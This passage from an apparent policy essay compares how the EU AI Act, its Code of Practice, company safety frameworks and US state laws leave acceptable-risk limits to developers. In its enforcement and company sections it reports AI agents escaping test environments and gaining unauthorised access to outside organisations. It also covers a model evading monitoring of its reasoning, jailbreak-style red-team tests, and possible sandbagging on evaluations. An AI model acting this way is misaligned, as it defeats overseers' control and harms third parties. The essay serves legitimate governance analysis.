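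Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, an authority could tell a company that its 3% threshold was too high, even if the company had set it carefully and kept to it. But the authority has no figure to work from either. The Act takes its definition of a product "presenting a risk" from an older EU regulation on market surveillance, under which the product's potential for harm must go beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose. The definition again uses the passive voice and does not specify who makes that judgment. In a dispute, the provider and the authority would be arguing about the undefined word "acceptable", and a court would have to settle it.

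Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would act as their single contact point for market surveillance, but 高 reports that only eight had done so by March 2026.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 appeared stricter. It required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible" and required the residual risk to be judged acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this test was unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard and needs a principled reason to stop.

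Their evidence came from medical devices. The phrase "as far as possible" appears in the EU's medical device rules, which define it as reducing risk without harming the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal copied the phrase but left out the definition. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh costs. ISO and the Commission later clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, without taking economic considerations into account. The group representing certification bodies reported that it was no longer clear when a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep weighing costs but put the analysis in a separate document.

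The strongest part of the argument is that manufacturers kept considering money after a rule told them to stop, and the rule made their reasoning harder for others to examine. Certification bodies accepted "state-of-the-art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that "state-of-the-art" meant something close to current good practice in the industry. They feared that AI companies would likewise look to the leading developers, and Google had just announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

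The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to limit the duty to risks "most likely to occur", which could have excluded unlikely disasters. It also proposed the restriction, now in paragraph 3, to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. Parliament's amendments relied more openly on reasonableness. They would have required providers to ensure that residual risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable", reduce risks as far as technically feasible, involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and weigh their measures against the system's potential benefits.

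Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's version because courts already know how to apply reasonableness. In common-law negligence cases, a court considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the activity's usefulness. The last factor explains why speed limits are not set at five kilometres an hour. But if a product does little good, even a modest risk may be unreasonable.

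They also took seriously the objection that engineers should not make such judgements when their company has a commercial interest in the answer. The Commission had once called deciding on acceptable risk an "eminently political responsibility". They proposed giving risk more weight than cost, involving affected people in the process and having regulators guide or make the decisions. Without those additions, a reasonableness test would only give the provider a more respectable justification for what it already wanted to do.

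The final Act took only part of this advice. It replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" and requires measures that are "appropriate and targeted". But it leaves out "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable", the involvement of outside stakeholders, and the instruction to weigh benefits. The legislature relaxed the Commission's test without adopting the safeguards that Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought a looser test needed to be trustworthy.

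### Three places to stop

The effect of this vagueness is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a company's recruitment software screens 10,000 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 500 of them. The company could retrain it on better data for €100,000 and prevent 200 of those mistakes. A second model to recheck borderline applications would cost €600,000 and prevent another 150. Rebuilding the software from scratch would cost €6 million and prevent 50 more. Each mistake prevented would cost €500 by retraining, €4,000 with the second model and €120,000 by rebuilding. (All the figures are invented.)

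Suppose also that sparing one applicant a wrongful rejection is worth €2,000. On an ordinary cost–benefit test, the company would only retrain the software, leaving 300 wrongful rejections a year. Under ALARP, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought would suit the Act well, it would probably have to add the second model too, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could still refuse to rebuild, which would cost sixty times the benefit, so 150 wrongful rejections would remain. If "technically feasible" covers anything engineers can do at any price, the company must rebuild, leaving 100.

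A lawyer could defend each of these results from the text of the Act. The strictest result has support because the words "technically feasible" do not mention cost. The cost–benefit test has support because the legislature dropped "as far as possible", asked for "appropriate" measures and made support for innovation one of the Act's aims. ALARP is a compromise that allows for cost but gives priority to the health, safety and rights the Act is supposed to protect. It seems the most sensible of the three, though Article 9 does not require a provider to choose it.

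Even after the company has stopped, somebody has to decide whether 300, 150 or 100 wrongful rejections are acceptable. The procedure in Article 9 closely resembles the one in the ISO/IEC safety guide, which ties tolerable risk to society's values. If "acceptable" has that meaning here, the company cannot defend its figure by pointing to its own appetite for risk. It might point out instead that human recruiters wrongly reject 800, but it is unclear whether that would count. The Act classifies systems by their risks, not their benefits, and the final text omits Parliament's instruction to weigh the two. But it is hard to call any risk acceptable without asking what people get in return.

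Courts and regulators may also have to decide these questions after something has gone wrong, when an unlikely accident looks more predictable than it was. They could avoid this bias by asking only whether the provider decided carefully on the information it had, as courts in some countries do when shareholders sue directors over a business decision. That would be fairer to providers, but it would also turn Article 9(5) into a process standard, since a careful decision to accept a high risk would satisfy it.

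### Standards and dates

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on AI risk management, known in draft as prEN 18228. If the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The Commission asked for general standards rather than one for each high-risk use, so prEN 18228 is unlikely to fix a maximum error rate for recruitment software or exam marking. It could still set out how providers should write criteria, who should approve them and what evidence to keep, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

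If the standard did contain limits, critics would question CEN and CENELEC's right to set them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies had the legitimacy or expertise to decide how much risk to fundamental rights people should bear. Most of these bodies' members are industry insiders, and civil society groups often lack the money, status or even eligibility to take part. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred guidance from the Commission, which at least answers to elected institutions.

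No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The legislature has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Until those dates, no authority can enforce Article 9(5) and no court can interpret it in a case against a provider.

### The Code of Practice

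The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because they have too many uses for Article 9 to work. These rules already apply. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 sets no limit on the risk and does not use the word "acceptable".

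The *Code of Practice* (2025) fills this gap. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake for the safety and security chapter. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Signing is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, but a company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI is among the companies that have written a document specifically to satisfy the Code.

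A signatory starts by identifying systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The estimates can be numerical, but the Code also permits a score such as "moderate" or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

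Under Measure 4.1, the company sets the criteria for accepting a risk. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do and, if it chooses, on other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For risks other than the compulsory four, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The company then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify in writing how this method "ensures" that they are.

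Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into simulated corporate networks without human help. It sets a tier at 30 break-ins out of 100 attempts and decides that a model below that tier is acceptable for general release with its ordinary safeguards. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that users will get around the safeguards. The company therefore treats a model that scores 20 as though it had reached the tier.

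Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the model in the example scores 24, the company must hold it back or restrict it, add safeguards, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw it. The company must also act when it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

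Measure 4.2 is much firmer than NIST's framework, but the Code does not limit how high a provider can set its tiers. A competitor could set its tier at 90 break-ins out of 100, with a margin of five, and release the same model without further safeguards. Its tier would be just as measurable, and the model would not have reached it.

### Why it matters that the company writes its criteria first

A company that chooses its own risk limit still gives up some freedom by writing it down in advance. Without written criteria, managers who saw a risk score of 24 could decide that 24 was acceptable. They would have a finished model, impatient customers and a lot of money already spent, and they could probably find an argument for accepting the score. With a written limit of 20, they have to stop or change the limit.

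The Code requires a company to disclose any change to its limit. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming the framework or any update to it. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. A company that raised its limit from 20 to 30 the week after its model scored 24 would therefore have to explain the change to the AI Office.

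For each model it releases, the company also submits a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months even if none does. Outsiders can therefore hold the company to its own reasoning, which is harder when a company says only that it considers a model safe.

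Fixing the criteria in advance prevents a company from making exceptions under pressure, but it doesn't prevent the company from choosing a lenient limit. A company's first framework need only be in place two weeks before release. By then the company will have tested the model and may know its scores, and setting a tier just above a known score would obey the letter of the Code. Even a company that writes its tiers years ahead can forecast what its models will do, as the Code requires, and then set the tiers above the level it expects its models to reach.

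### What the AI Office can do about weak criteria

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

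The AI Office could easily challenge a company's criteria if a tier was not measurable, the safety margin was missing, or the company had given no justification. The competitor whose tier is at 90 break-ins would be harder to challenge, but the AI Office could cite the Code's requirements that the tiers and the margin be "appropriate" and that the company's justification show that its method ensures acceptable risk. The last requirement would be pointless if "acceptable" meant only whatever the company's criteria allowed, so the better reading is that the criteria themselves can fail to meet it.

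The AI Office could also compare companies. It receives every signatory's framework without redactions, and the Code requires each framework to be "state-of-the-art". If four companies set the tier at 30 and a fifth sets it at 90, the AI Office has a good argument against the fifth. If all five choose 90, comparing them doesn't help, and the AI Office would have to argue from the evidence about cyberattacks that 90 is too dangerous for Europe.

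Because the Code is voluntary, weak criteria do not in themselves break the law. To act, the AI Office would have to show either that the company had failed in its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk, or that the Office's own evaluation of the model had raised serious and substantiated concern about such a risk. The company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would have the final say on what Article 55 requires.

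The AI Office also has little time to act before a model is released, and the Act does not require its approval. A company must give the Office its first framework no later than about a week before release, but it can wait until the day of release to provide the report on the model. If the Office agrees, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the company promptly sends its reasons for proceeding.

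Contesting a company's judgement requires staff who can run their own tests. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 across all the teams implementing the Act. In a November open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, two other organisations, and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

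### The first requests for information

The AI Office has started to use its powers, but there is no public case in which it has rejected a company's criteria for acceptable risk. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Those questions may well have covered acceptance criteria, but no public decision has followed.

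The best-known requests concern accidents. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk notes that the Commission has since asked how the two companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. That comes close to asking whether their earlier judgements were good enough, though the companies could answer by describing tighter security around the testing environment rather than a stricter limit on acceptable risk.

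The Act may also not cover these incidents, because it exempts research before a product reaches the market and both happened during tests. Google has reported a similar incident, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites legal experts who question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise not even to continue developing a model unless they find the risk acceptable. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to enforce that promise until the company releases the model.

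The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg has reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

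## Company safety policies: developers write their own thresholds

Frontier developers were setting their own limits before the Code of Practice asked them to. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the model had adequate safeguards. Each also promised to explain how it had chosen its thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

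The Seoul signatories' promise not to proceed is as firm as anything in the Code, but it depends on thresholds that each company defines for itself. The companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", so a government could advise on the thresholds but not set them. HSE drew its line between tolerable and intolerable risk for nuclear plants that other organisations wanted to run, whereas the signatories drew theirs for their own products. They could base a threshold on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, and most chose abilities.

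### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, tracks AI abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI compares that help with what the same people could have done with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could have found that year does not reach the threshold.

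OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover the process from the first idea to the weapon's release, including fixing problems in the laboratory. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts may then investigate further, for example through laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

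A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls that make it hard to steal. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

This specifies an ability, a test and a safeguard, but not a level of risk. To take invented figures, suppose a model reaches the cybersecurity threshold and 1,000 people a year try to use it to attack hospitals. The safeguards stop 99% of them, and two of the remaining ten do serious damage that they could not have done without the model. If 10,000 people try, there are twenty serious attacks, even though the model, its test score and the safeguards are the same. To limit risk directly, the company would have to estimate how many people will try and how many will succeed, and then decide how many serious attacks are too many.

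OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, using scenarios of how the harm could happen. But its policy does not set a likelihood above which the company would refuse to release a model.

### What each policy accepts

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The word "sufficiently" allows the company to stop short of reducing the risk as far as possible, and the policy does not specify where. OpenAI's staff also choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but they do so for a particular release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, argues as its main criticism of the safeguards that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI barely indicates how sure it must be that they work.

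The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, works in much the same way. It calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and applies them to weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might resist human control. When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The company releases the model only if it finds that the risk is down to "an acceptable level", which the framework does not define.

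xAI gave actual numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. These are real limits, because anyone who ran the tests could find the company in breach. But they limit answers to test questions, and xAI did not translate them into a probability of harm. The limit on dishonesty also shows that a number need not be strict, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

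Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer whose model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but since February 2026 it has presented such standards as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify it.

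The four policies differ considerably in how much they require of the company. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning about the remaining risk, while xAI only had to pass its tests. But none of the policies specifies how likely a catastrophe has to be before the company stops.

### Tiers and a "holistic judgment"

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The policy serves as the framework that California law requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU's Code requires.

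The law widened the range of harms OpenAI considers when deciding whether a frontier model is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would be far too small to meet the framework's definition, but the newer document would cover it. OpenAI's other safety measures may also address these smaller harms.

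The tests of ability changed much less. The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI added a first tier below them for models that provide little more than public sources do.

OpenAI's section on accepting risk follows the Code closely. If residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It reviews the tiers, allows for "appropriate safety margins", and documents why the risks are acceptable and what could change that conclusion. It gives no figure for the acceptable level or the margin. As its only example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

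OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This has advantages over following a score mechanically, because a committee can consider whether the model saw the test questions in training or performed badly on purpose. But a regulator would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken such a rule, because the company could always say that other evidence outweighed the score.

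The AI Office may have an easier case against OpenAI on harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for its four compulsory risks, including manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it, saying that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The AI Office receives a fuller version of OpenAI's framework, which may contain these tiers.

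### What happened when a model reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its policy. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had already seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

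For a model at this level, the April 2025 policy required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The policy did not contain that standard. After its agent hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. In its 1 September post, it described the protections a Critical model needs and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

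Part of the evidence came from tests designed to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, although other layers, such as automated filters and account monitoring, might have caught it. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. It also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its written reasoning when testers instructed it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning.

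Because of the policy, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards, and at first restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided when the model had crossed it, wrote the standard for the safeguards, and judged that it had met that standard.

### Anthropic weighs the risk against the benefits

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy, rates four kinds of catastrophic risk in words. It gives the rating "very low but not negligible" both to the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the organisations using them and to the risk that they would help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risks from automated research "very low", and those from new kinds of weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

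Anthropic then concluded that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The main benefit it cited was its position as a leading AI company, which lets it develop safety methods that others can copy, inform policymakers and direct AI towards useful purposes. Its examples include research on how models work internally and discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits. The company conceded that it did not see this position as worth preserving "at all costs", and that it would have to rely more on the argument from benefits if the risks rose.

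Anthropic's list of risks and benefits is more open than the EU's Article 9, which does not tell a provider to weigh benefits at all. Critics can dispute each item, but the company did not give the risks and benefits a common measure, so nobody can see how much larger the risk would have to be to change the result. The company was also judging the social value of its own survival as a competitor, which is hard to do impartially.

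METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, was the first to propose policies of this kind. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. METR had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument and about how Anthropic interpreted evidence of its staff's use of the model.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Anthropic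 did not plan to release that model, but its staff were using it heavily, and the company was not broadly slowing its development.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described another disclosure in the August report, that exchanges with contractors had run for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The February report had listed such filters among the safeguards behind its rating for known weapons. A company that reasons carefully can therefore still misjudge its residual risk if it is wrong about which safeguards are working.

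METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risks from the models covered had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold even with access to much of the same confidential evidence.

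Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic adjusted its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the August report's coverage of its models. The July version clarifies that AI tools could be speeding up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation, which the company published in a changelog, is reasonable, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

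### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can act without its advice, and makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk.

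Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. At least 200 employees see the full report. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer has the same limitation as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor.

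Google DeepMind leaves approval to the "appropriate corporate governance body". xAI's 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", people responsible for reducing a particular risk. None of the four companies gives a regulator or the public a vote on whether to accept a risk, though laws may still let a regulator intervene.

Employees do not always share their leaders' judgement. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow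 its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

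Anthropic was willing to pause in this case. Its policy had always allowed extra caution, and the July 2026 version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. So the pause came from a decision by the company's leaders, not from a new written limit, and they can end it.

Developers also have investors to consider. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the center had published a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. The statement now has over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. A chief executive who holds back a model gives up revenue that new shareholders expect. The chief executive may still decide well, but this pressure is a reason to want someone else to check the decision.

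### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires developers to consider catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes a great deal of harm, including discrimination and damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents, but a developer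 cannot narrow it.

The act also requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The developer must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

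The developer still writes the thresholds. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses them, but sets no maximum. As in the two hospitals' audits, this can favour whoever sets the laxer limit. A company that exceeds its own strict threshold may have to pay a penalty, while one with a looser threshold can release an equally dangerous model and comply. The 50 deaths in the definition do not prevent this, because they set how severe an incident must be to count, not how probable it may be.

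New York came close to setting a different kind of limit, one that courts could review. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk first, as under the EU's Article 9. The wording was vague, but a court could have found the developer's limit unreasonable even if the developer had carefully documented its decision.

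Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and aligned most of the text with California's law. New York kept some stricter provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give New York more information about how developers judge risk, but no general standard for rejecting their judgement.

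### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria are drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

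Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35% of the second group, or about 9% of the total score. A company earns some credit for describing its tolerance in words, more for giving probabilities for particular scenarios, and the most for quantifying both probability and severity. It can earn the remaining credit by consulting the public or regulators, and by justifying any tolerance that departs from the norms of other industries.

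The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the low scores partly reflected weaknesses that all the companies shared. Nearly all of them lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, and most had not specified a level of AI capability at which they would pause development.

These scores measure what the companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The weights reflect a view about what matters, and a company could leave out its risk tolerance altogether and still score about 91%. Since the scoring, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI published a second framework, but neither document supplies the missing figure.

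The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, also objects that no company's framework states how much risk would remain if the company did everything it promised. This is still true of the four policies compared above. OpenAI requires an internal assessment of residual risk before it releases a High model, but its policy does not set or predict the result.

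Anthropic's Risk Reports partly answer the complaint, because they rate the remaining risk and let outsiders dispute the rating. But a rating of "very low" could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the first amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and the second to one. A reader who would accept only the lower risk cannot tell from the rating whether Anthropic has accepted the higher one.

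### The frameworks side by side

Each framework settles some of the five matters that determine whether a dangerous system can go ahead. They leave the limit on acceptable risk to the adopter more often than any of the other four.

| Framework | Harms that count | Process | Measurement | Limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Broad, from individuals to society and the planet | Recommended; the adopter selects the parts it wants | The adopter chooses | The adopter chooses | Nobody, unless the adopter or another rule arranges it |
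| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effects on the organisation, individuals and societies | Required for a certificate | The organisation chooses a method that gives consistent results | The organisation writes its own criteria | An auditor, against those criteria |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Required by law from December 2027 | The provider fixes metrics and thresholds before testing | "Acceptable", as the provider judges first; the Act bans some uses outright | National authorities, then courts |
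| EU Code of Practice | Four compulsory systemic risks and any others the company identifies | Detailed, for companies that sign | The company defines measurable tiers | The company sets its tiers and must justify them | The AI Office, through its powers under the Act |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic incidents, as the law defines them | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | State authorities, mainly against the developer's own framework |
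| Company policies | Each company chooses; mostly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The company writes its own | Mostly tests of ability that the company selects | The company chooses, usually in words | Executives and boards, with some outside review |

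## Reasons for leaving the limit to adopters, and how far each one goes

There are five main arguments for leaving the limit on acceptable risk to the adopter. Some come from NIST and AI developers, and others draw on older work about nuclear power and toxic chemicals. They do not all support the same conclusion. An argument might show that a framework's drafters need not state a limit, or that the limit should vary from one use of AI to another. Neither conclusion would show that each adopter should be free to choose its own limit, because somebody else could still set it.

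### Acceptability depends on the use and the alternatives

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues studied how societies decide which technological hazards to live with. They published a book version, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. Their central point is that people accept options, not risks as such. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation with a 2% chance of death would refuse it if a tablet worked just as well. The choice depends on the alternatives and on what people value and believe, so no "single all-purpose number" can express acceptable risk for a society.

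A defender of open frameworks can argue that the adopter should set the limit, because whether an AI system's risk is acceptable depends on what the system does and what the adopter could do instead. Both vary between adopters, and each adopter knows them better than a distant committee does.

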